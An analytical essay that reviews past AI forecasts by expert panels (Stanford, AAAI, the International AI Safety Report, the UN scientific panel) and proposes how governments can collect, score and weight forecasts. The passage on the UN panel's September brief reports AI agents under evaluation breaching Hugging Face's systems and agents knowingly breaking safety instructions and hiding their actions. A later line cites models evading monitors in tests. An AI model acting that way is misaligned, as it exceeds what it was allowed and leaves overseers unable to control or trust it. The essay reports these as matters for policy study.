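Horvitz's panel led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which plans to assess AI every five years for at least a century. Seventeen experts led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas wrote its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), which described the likely effects of AI on a typical North American city by 2030. The committee overseeing them invited later readers to learn from the report's "failures and successes" as a prediction. The table checks the report's predictions four years before 2030.

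| Statement in 2016 | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving transport will be commonplace | "soon" | Not yet, though driverless taxis operate in some cities |
| Self-driving cars will be widely adopted (quoted from another forecast) | 2020 | Wrong |
| Traffic jams and parking problems will become obsolete | by 2030 | Very unlikely |
| Home robots will remain limited to narrow uses | "the foreseeable future" | Right so far |
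| Research on robot arms will become useful in the home | "perhaps around 2025" | Too early for ordinary homes |
| AI will replace tasks more than whole jobs | "the near term" | Largely right |
| Older forms of AI will return as deep learning reaches its limits | by about 2031 | Partly right |

The last row needs some explanation. Deep learning trains large networks of simple connected units on examples, while many older methods follow explicit rules of logic. Deep learning still underlies the most capable systems, but companies have begun using logical methods to check those systems' answers.

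The panel's worst miss was leaving out a single kind of AI system that would affect most fields at once. It found no "general purpose" AI in 2016 and wrote that each application needed years of specialised research, which was a fair description at the time. It also wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue". ChatGPT appeared six years later, and by the end of 2025 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. The panel had divided its subject into eight areas, such as transport and education, and expected uneven progress among them, which left little room for such a system. *Technology Review*'s lists of breakthroughs had similarly left out smartphones.

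Other forecasts from 2016 allow a rough comparison of institutions, individual experts and crowds. The machine learning researchers whom Katja Grace surveyed gave an even chance that AI could drive a truck by 2027. A vehicle has to work before it can become commonplace, so the Stanford panel was considerably more optimistic than this crowd, and the crowd was closer. On medicine, the panel warned that clinical applications were slow to leave the laboratory and that AI would have to work closely with doctors. That was much better guidance than Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. These two comparisons are too little evidence to rank the three sources.

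### What 76% of respondents doubted

AAAI returned to the subject in 2024, when its president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to review 17 topics. In March 2025 it published their chapters (AAAI, 2025), along with a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics and a fifth students. The most quoted result, reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence.

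The panel published a crowd's opinion, and the 76% is the share of people who answered "unlikely", not a probability. If those people all meant a 5% chance and everyone else meant 60%, the average probability would be 18%. If they meant 25%, the average would be 33%, but the published figure would still be 76%.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the questions on general intelligence were also optional, the 76% describes only the people interested enough to answer them.

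The answer would be difficult to score even if general intelligence arrived, because the question had no date and the meaning of "current approaches" was changing. Developers were already moving from simply training bigger models to letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem. If that method led to general intelligence, sceptics would call it a new idea and dispute optimists' claim that it was scaling.

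Two other answers are easier to check. About 60% of respondents disagreed that researchers would soon stop AI systems from producing falsehoods or, more broadly, make them trustworthy. They were right for at least a year, since Bengio and colleagues still listed fabricated information among the failures of AI systems in February 2026. About 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Four months after publication, general-purpose AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This counts against the majority view but doesn't refute it, because human-level reasoning covers more than mathematics.

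The chapter on ethics and safety suggests why AI researchers make so few forecasts. Its chairs, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, recall that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, so researchers learned to leave speculation about the future to others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They add that even five years earlier most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behaviour with instructions in plain English. The risk a bold forecast poses to a researcher's reputation, which in theory should keep experts close to their colleagues' views, seems to have kept many from forecasting at all.

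The panels also share members. Seven of the 24 people Rossi chose had chaired the 2008-09 panel or written or overseen the 2016 study. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, contributed to the AAAI chapter on general intelligence while chairing the *International AI Safety Report*, and now co-chairs the UN's panel. Agreement between these bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their members did not overlap.

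### A report overtaken before publication

Governments that met at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) appeared in May 2024 and described the research as "not yet settled science". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts.

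For the second edition, a team of more than 30 writers sent drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries. Neither edition recommends policies. According to a disclaimer in the first edition, it does not represent the views of the chair or of any particular writer or adviser, so a wrong prediction would not count against any individual's record.

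Bengio's team handled disagreement by listing the positions. In the first edition, they wrote that future progress could be anything from "slow to extremely rapid". Some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. Readers can't tell how many experts held each view, but the list preserves the extreme views that committees tend to drop when they agree on a single range, as the climate panel did with ice sheets in 2007.

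Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced early results from its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He also took the results as evidence that progress "may remain high or even accelerate", which proved right. His note, written in a few weeks, gave readers a clearer sense of direction than the text the group had agreed on, although the group had pointed out that letting models compute for longer might speed up progress.

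The first edition does contain one projection with numbers and dates. If recent trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with roughly 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023, and with 10,000 times as much by 2030. The writers put recent growth at about four times a year, and the two can be compared:

4³ = 64 after three years, and 4⁷ ≈ 16,000 after seven.

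The projection therefore runs a little above the trend to 2026 and a little below it to 2030. Between those dates it implies growth of only about 3.2 times a year, or roughly 100 times over the four years. The first deadline is less than a month away, but where developers keep their figures secret, checking the projection will depend on outside estimates. The projection may also matter less than it seemed, because Bengio and colleagues found a year later that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after the main training run.

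Bengio's team then tried to publish faster. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), published in October, was the first in a series of short "Key Updates". Bengio wrote in the foreword that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication.

The second full edition appeared in February 2026, covered evidence from before December 2025, and also went out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If "reliably" means succeeding 80% of the time, METR's measurement of that task length had passed three hours by early May, about six times as long.

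Their projection for 2030, that AI would complete software tasks that take engineers several days, has also nearly come true. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, though only half the time, which is a looser standard. The projection has not formally failed, because it assumed a constant pace and the pace increased, but an official who had planned for 2030 would still have been unprepared.

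### The UN panel and its doubling time

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's members, who serve in their personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. The panel is mandated to produce yearly reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without prescribing policy, and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The UN does not review or approve its findings.

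The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for a conference of governments in Geneva. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel expects AI systems to increasingly carry out real-world tasks on their own in the near term, though shortages of energy and good data may limit growth. Later, it expects AI that improves itself to become more deeply embedded in the economy and to converge with quantum computing and biotechnology. The near-term change was already under way when the panel wrote the report, and the later developments have no date.

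According to Reuters, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. METR's November figure is 3.6 months, just below that range. The panel may have been too cautious, but only if the two figures measure the same thing.

The panel's doubling time and METR's are probably the same kind of measure. Reuters wrote of "complexity", but its story describes work that takes people days or weeks, so the unit is human working time. METR also measures tasks by the time skilled people need for them. The ends of the panel's range match the long-run doubling time of seven months that Bengio and colleagues cite and the four months that Daniel Kokotajlo had adopted for recent progress.

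A difference in the required success rate would not necessarily matter. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ],

where *h* is the length at which it succeeds half the time and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then *h* × 0.25^(1/*b*). As long as *b* stays the same, this is a fixed fraction of *h*, so both lengths double at the same pace.

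The choice of tasks and dates matters more. METR's latest results include a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time depends on the months over which it is calculated. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about one hour half the time. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months. By this rough calculation, which mixes old and new tasks, the panel's range was correct, but only its faster end was useful.

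| Doubling time | Growth in task length after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 116 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | about 4,100 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | about 10,300 times |

The gap between 3.6 and four months is small compared with the panel's range. After two years, that range runs from an 11-fold to a 64-fold increase, and a government would prepare very differently for the two extremes.

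In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow when an AI has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The immediate lesson, in its view, was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

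The incident also bears on older statements. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. They meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. People did stop the agents, so the incident does not contradict them under that definition. It comes much closer to the UN panel's looser definition, under which people need only be unable to control a system reliably. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published with the February report, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The Stanford panel wrote in 2016 that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. That was correct for several years, and "near" is vague enough that the forecast may have been entirely correct.

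### Shared evidence as the purpose

Most of these panels did work other than forecasting, so it would be unfair to judge them only as forecasters. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, makes the case for the UN panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke argues that governments need assessments they regard as legitimate, meaning responsive to their priorities and representative of different countries, and that scientists need enough independence to publish findings that governments dislike. Oweke thinks the climate and biodiversity panels have shown that when an institution has both legitimacy and independence, governments can act together because they accept the same evidence.

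A government that distrusts a private institute's poll may accept the same fact from people whom the General Assembly appointed. Many countries also lack the staff to assess advanced AI themselves, and a shared report gives them a basis for argument that a survey median cannot easily provide. For these governments, an agreed account of what AI can already do may be more useful than a probability forecast for 2030.

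Official panels have to trade speed against scrutiny. The climate panel takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, which allows extensive review. The UN's AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report four months later, and its briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports. Its independence is also questionable, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel is run, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution that created the panel left its rules of procedure largely undefined.

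Government-appointed panels may avoid probabilities because they need legitimacy, and a number is easier to dispute than a list of views. The AAAI and Stanford panels needed no government's consent but were just as reluctant to give numbers, more likely because their members habitually avoid speculation. Many of the same researchers now advise the governments' panels.

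## How AI governance bodies can collect and weight forecasts

A government panel on AI could keep its agreed text, which other governments trust, and separately ask its members for probabilities. The procedure below combines the methods that did best in experiments and tournaments. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI policy, so the evidence supports the individual steps better than their combination.

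### A procedure for one round of forecasts

1. Define the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the outcome. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to revise their assumptions once AI systems can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" on their own. That is a sensible trigger, but two officials could disagree about whether it had happened. A scorable version would ask whether METR will estimate, by 31 December 2027, that a public model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take skilled people 80 hours. The success rate has to be in the question because a model reaches 80% success later than 50%. Forecasters of the Soviet bomb left out such details, and the CIA's director could afterwards choose the date that flattered the agency.

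2. Collect private estimates before anyone meets. Each forecaster gives a probability and a few sentences of reasons. Ten to twenty people are enough if they have varied backgrounds, because larger numbers add little once errors are shared. The organiser should send out briefing papers after this step, since forecasters who have all read the same report will tend to make the same mistakes.

3. Add a trend baseline, and fix it before the outcome is known. METR's November 2026 estimate for the best public models was 27 hours. Reaching 80 hours takes log₂(80/27), or about 1.6, doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that happens in May 2027, and at the older rate of seven months it happens in October. Both dates fall before the deadline, so a forecaster who gives the event a 30% chance should explain what will slow progress down. The IEA's solar forecasters would have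 had to answer the same question every year.

4. Discuss the question in several groups of four or five. The chair asks each person for facts that the others may not have, because groups left to themselves talk mostly about what everyone already knows. Groups should also break the question into parts, such as how fast models will improve and whether METR will still be able to measure them.

5. Ask everyone to estimate again in private, and take the median. Nobody has to agree with anybody, and one person who answers "never" cannot drag the result far.

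6. Publish the median, the full range and the reasons of those who disagree. If nine members give 1% and the tenth gives 31%, readers should see all ten numbers. ALPAC printed Victor Yngve's dissenting letter in 1966, and it has aged better than the committee's conclusion. A panel that wants to write "unlikely" can still do so if it puts the number beside the word.

7. Score every forecast against the baseline, including the embarrassing ones.

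8. Repeat the round every month or quarter, with some of the same people and some identical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute already questions its LEAP panel monthly. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

Scoring needs far more questions than a committee would think of writing. Suppose one group is truly better than another by 0.03 on the Brier scale, and the difference between their scores on a single question typically varies by 0.15. The average difference over *n* questions then has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*. For the lead to be twice its standard error,

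*n* = (2 × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 100.

At ten questions a year, the panel would need a decade to learn whom to trust.

Language models can write and settle many of these questions cheaply. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers had AI systems produce and settle 1,499 questions. Expert forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample of 149 as written and rejected 8% outright. One expert checked 100 of the settled questions and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have cancelled. Wrong answers hurt confident forecasters most, since someone who gave 90% to the true outcome gets a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01. A person should therefore check any result that decides who gets more weight.

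### How much weight to give each group

The four AI questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are the best data for a worked example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists them with their probabilities. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that outcome favours the experts over the superforecasters.

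| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The same advance in language models produced all four results, so they can be counted as one surprise of average strength. An official who had trusted the two groups equally would then favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1, which is the fourth root of 65. Counting the results as four independent surprises would make the odds 65 to 1, and the official could practically ignore the superforecasters.

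The true value lies between these figures, and the formula for correlated forecasters gives a rough estimate of it. If the outcomes have a correlation of *r*, four of them count as 4/(1 + 3*r*) independent ones, and the official raises the average ratio of 2.8 to that power. The formula is meant for averages, so the middle rows of the next table are approximate. The last column applies each weight to a question that is still open. In 2022, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

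| Correlation between the four outcomes | Independent questions they are worth | Odds in favour of experts | Combined forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 to 1 | 7.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 6.9% |
| Four questions ignored, equal weights | | 1 to 1 | 5% |

Weighting the experts over the superforecasters at 2.8 to 1 instead of 65 to 1 moves the combined forecast by only two percentage points, because the experts still get about three quarters of the weight. The choice has a larger effect on how officials respond to later results. An official who starts at 65 to 1 would need to see a long run of successes from the superforecasters before taking them seriously again, while at 2.8 to 1 a single clear success could restore equal weights.

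AI experts should get extra weight only on subjects where they have been more accurate. Over all 38 questions settled by 2025, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. A panel could reasonably weight AI experts at about three to one on the capabilities of AI systems over the next few years, and weight everyone equally on energy, employment or the speed of adoption. The experts' extra weight should also shrink over time, because superforecasters have moved towards the experts' views since 2022 and may no longer make the assumption that caused their earlier errors.

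The average should also include a trend-line forecast, since the tournament's medians were no more accurate than the trend line. Once a panel has scored enough of each individual's answers, it could use Cooke's performance weighting to adjust their weights. Until then, a famous forecaster's estimate should count as one answer among many, even after a striking success.

Institutional reports rarely give probabilities, so most cannot be included in the calculation. They are most useful as a source of checked facts for the discussion. If a committee publishes a probability, the official should count it as one discussion group's answer, however many members signed it.

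### Forecasters inside the companies

Employees of AI companies use models months before the public does. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that employees produced more code and closed more sales as they adopted the tools. Outside forecasters could not have observed these changes in August.

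*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared such insiders with the public and found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered in August, and that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Like the 76% in AAAI's survey of researchers, the 91% is a share of respondents, not a probability, so a panel cannot include it directly in its average forecast.

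Knowledge is only one explanation of the gap. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, so employees who own its shares gain when investors expect rapid progress. People who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to apply to work there. The staff's answers come from an internal poll, and Anthropic does not present them as the company's forecast.

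If employees expect more because they see new models sooner, public expectations should move towards theirs as the models come out. Morning Consult, the polling firm, surveyed another 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The rise fits this explanation, but the respondents had volunteered for an online panel, and one rise over a few weeks doesn't show that the employees' final figure is correct.

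The survey also suggests which questions to put to insiders. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ far more in their beliefs about future capabilities than in how they connect AI to unemployment. Company staff would therefore tell a regulator little about the labour market that it could not learn from others, but they might tell it a good deal about the next model.

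Insiders can misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that the highest estimates are overstated.

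Before asking insiders for opinions, regulators should therefore ask them for facts, such as the best score of any internal model on a named test, the share of experiments that AI agents run without help, and the planned date of the next release. The most important early indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research, according to Sarma and colleagues, and AI companies hold almost all the data on it. Each company has reason not to report first, since doing so could alarm regulators or help its rivals. Sarma and colleagues propose common reporting formats, which the companies could adopt voluntarily or through an agreement that governments arrange.

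Company measurements also need checking. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when the company announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking instead of the one it released. A panel can still use insiders' forecasts if it lists them separately, asks insiders to declare their shares and lets them answer anonymously so that they can disagree with their employer. If insiders forecast more accurately than outsiders over a hundred scored questions, the panel can then give them more weight.

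### Channels governments already have

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then use its powers to demand information and evaluate the model. An alert must include reasons but doesn't need a probability. Because it concerns a particular model, it is poorly suited to warning about models that nobody has built yet. The experts could use the forecasting procedure to decide which developments to watch, and keep alerts for evidence they already have.

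Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both called AI safety institutes until 2025, test models, sometimes before release. Their work is mainly measurement, which supplies the baselines in the third step. Their staff can also see unreleased models without owning shares in the companies that make them, so they are well placed to check what insiders report. Sarma and colleagues want governments to expand this testing outside the companies.

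Governments have also run their own forecasting crowds, with less continuity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened Foretell to the public in 2020 to forecast developments in technology and security. Foretell broke questions too large to score into indicators that people could forecast over months. In 2022 the platform moved to a research laboratory at the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and RAND later took it over. In 2020 the US intelligence agencies closed their internal prediction market, which had competed with the Good Judgment Project's forecasts.

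Britain's Cabinet Office started an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in the same year. The Economist reported in 2021 that 1,300 forecasters from 41 parts of government and a few allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts there. That is enough to score people and departments, so a body such as the AI Security Institute could put its own questions to forecasters with a track record.

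These platforms recruited forecasters fairly easily, but keeping a platform open under one owner for ten years is harder. Only a long record can show who forecasts well five years ahead, so a sponsor should fund the archive of questions, answers and scores separately from the website to protect it from a change of owner or a budget cut.

### The design of 2010 and the recommendations of 2026

Long before ChatGPT, the Pentagon's research directorate and the Defense Intelligence Agency's warning office asked the National Research Council for advice on a continuous forecasting system that would spot disruptive technologies early. The council's committee described a system that would propose alternative futures and give officials more time to react. Crowds would suggest ideas and forecasts, experts would refine them, and the process would repeat. The first step in the committee's plan was to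 interview the officials who would use the system about their aims, and to go back to them regularly.

The National Research Council's *Evaluating Existing Persistent Forecasting Systems* examined three systems and judged that none met all the committee's requirements. Delta Scan, part of the British government's horizon-scanning programme, had turned the views of more than 250 experts into 100 papers about the next 50 years, but nobody had updated it since 2006. TechCast, founded at George Washington University in 1998, regularly surveyed about 100 experts on when technologies would reach wide use and updated its forecasts with each new answer. X2, from the forecasting organisation Institute for the Future, drew 7,000 players to one online game but had too few participants in each forecast to calculate meaningful probabilities.

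The committee compared the systems on six characteristics, including their data sources, methods and team diversity, but not on accuracy. Yet Delta Scan had made at least one checkable forecast, that government, industry and consumers would probably use radio tags widely to track objects by 2015. At that stage, the defence sponsors had asked the committee only to describe what a good system would need, not to design and build one.

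RAND's recommendations sixteen years later overlap with the 2010 design but put more stress on testing.

| | National Research Council, 2010 | Sarma and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any disruptive technology | Artificial general intelligence |
| Who should contribute | Experts and the public from many countries and cultures | More disciplines, including historians of technology and econometricians |
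| How often | Continuously | Near real time, with several indicators |
| What officials receive | Alternative futures and earlier warning | Scenarios, conditional forecasts and triggers for reassessment |
| How to check quality | By the system's openness, diversity and tools | By independent tests of influential models and comparison with outcomes |

The 2026 advice is better on checking, which the retrospective studies show was the main weakness of older forecasts. Sarma and colleagues value structured disagreement above consensus, because officials need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. They want forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, although models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of this advice. The researchers directed, checked and revised that draft.

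Sarma and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the move towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models as a strong signal because the methods are independent. Survey respondents read the models, traders read the surveys, and everyone saw the same chatbots improve. The shared move is therefore good evidence that informed opinion has changed, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right. Sarma and colleagues do rate specific dates as unreliable, and they note that their ratings measure consistency, not accuracy.

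They also advise planners to prepare for plausible, serious scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. That works for contingency plans, which are cheap, but a finance ministry dividing a limited budget between scenarios needs at least rough probabilities.

### Will the forecasts change decisions?

Officials often ignore probabilities, and there is a good reason for this. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any available action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues, who make this point, recommend conditional forecasts, which compare what would happen under different policies.

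Conditional forecasts can mislead unless the organisers word them carefully. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI incidents will become serious, and a licensing rule would make no difference to them. Governments adopt the rule 80% of the time if incidents become serious and 20% of the time if they don't. The chance of serious incidents, given that the rule exists, is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%,

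compared with about 10% if there is no rule. Accurate forecasters would report both figures, and a minister might conclude that licensing causes incidents. The remedy is to ask just before the decision and to show the forecasters the same evidence as the minister, so that the decision itself reveals little new about the world. The minister should also write down beforehand which probability would change the decision. A number with no such threshold attached is easy to ignore.

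Weighting forecasters by their scores is harder for rare disasters, because the scores arrive too late. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 5%, ten years without a catastrophe favour the first by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.99¹⁰/0.95¹⁰). Accuracy on short-range questions has not helped either, since in the tournament it had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

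A panel can still score forecasts of the steps that would probably precede a disaster, such as a model evading its monitors in a test or criminals using AI in a successful attack on a hospital. Good scores on these show that a forecaster understands how the risk is developing, but not whether they are right about the final step. The panel should therefore weight careful forecasters of the disaster itself equally and publish how far apart their estimates are.

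Published forecasts also change behaviour. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target the industry planned around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can attract money and speed up development, while a forecast that it is far off can make governments complacent. ALPAC's pessimism led sponsors to cut the research it had judged unpromising.

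Keeping forecasts secret would not solve this, because companies would still publish their own dates. It would be better to forecast what will happen if policy stays the same, and to record any later policy change beside the forecast. If a government acts on a warning and the harm doesn't come, the scorer can then set the question aside instead of counting it as a false alarm. The panel must decide in advance which policy changes will cancel a question, or forecasters will find a policy change to excuse their misses.

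### Acting before the forecasters agree

A precaution is worth its cost when the loss it is expected to prevent is larger. If the event has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and the precaution would remove a fraction *e* of that loss at a cost of *C*, then a government should act if

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose that artificial general intelligence arriving by 2030 would cost an unprepared country $10 billion, and that each precaution in the table would cut that loss by a tenth. The example uses the 2022 forecasts of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from experts.

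| Cost of the precaution | Worth it above | Superforecasters, 1% | Experts, 9% | Equal weights, 5% | Experts weighted 2.8 to 1, 6.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.5% | act | act | act | act |
| $60 million | 6% | wait | act | wait | act |
| $200 million | 20% | wait | wait | wait | wait |

The forecasters differ by a factor of nine, but whichever of them is right, the government should take the cheapest precaution at once and reject the most expensive one. Their disagreement and the weights given to their forecasts affect only the decision about the middle precaution. An official should therefore work out the threshold probability for acting first, and ask for more forecasting only when it falls within the panel's range. If a loss would be permanent, or too large for the country to recover from, the threshold should be lower than the formula gives.

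Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for an attack they consider unlikely without first agreeing on its probability. The researchers suggest basing each policy on the evidence most relevant to it. Safety and security rules would depend on what AI systems can do, help for displaced workers would depend on changes in the labour market, and investment in innovation would continue whatever the forecasts.

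Triggers of this kind fail if the response takes longer than the warning allows. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and must be in force when public models can do 80-hour tasks. If task lengths double every seven months, they grow about elevenfold in two years, so work on the law has to start when models can do tasks of about seven hours. If they double every four months, they grow 64-fold, and work has to start at 1.25 hours. The best models passed both lengths before METR's November estimate. A government can still pass the law now, have its strictest duties take effect only when public models are measured at 80 hours, and hire the inspectors before then.
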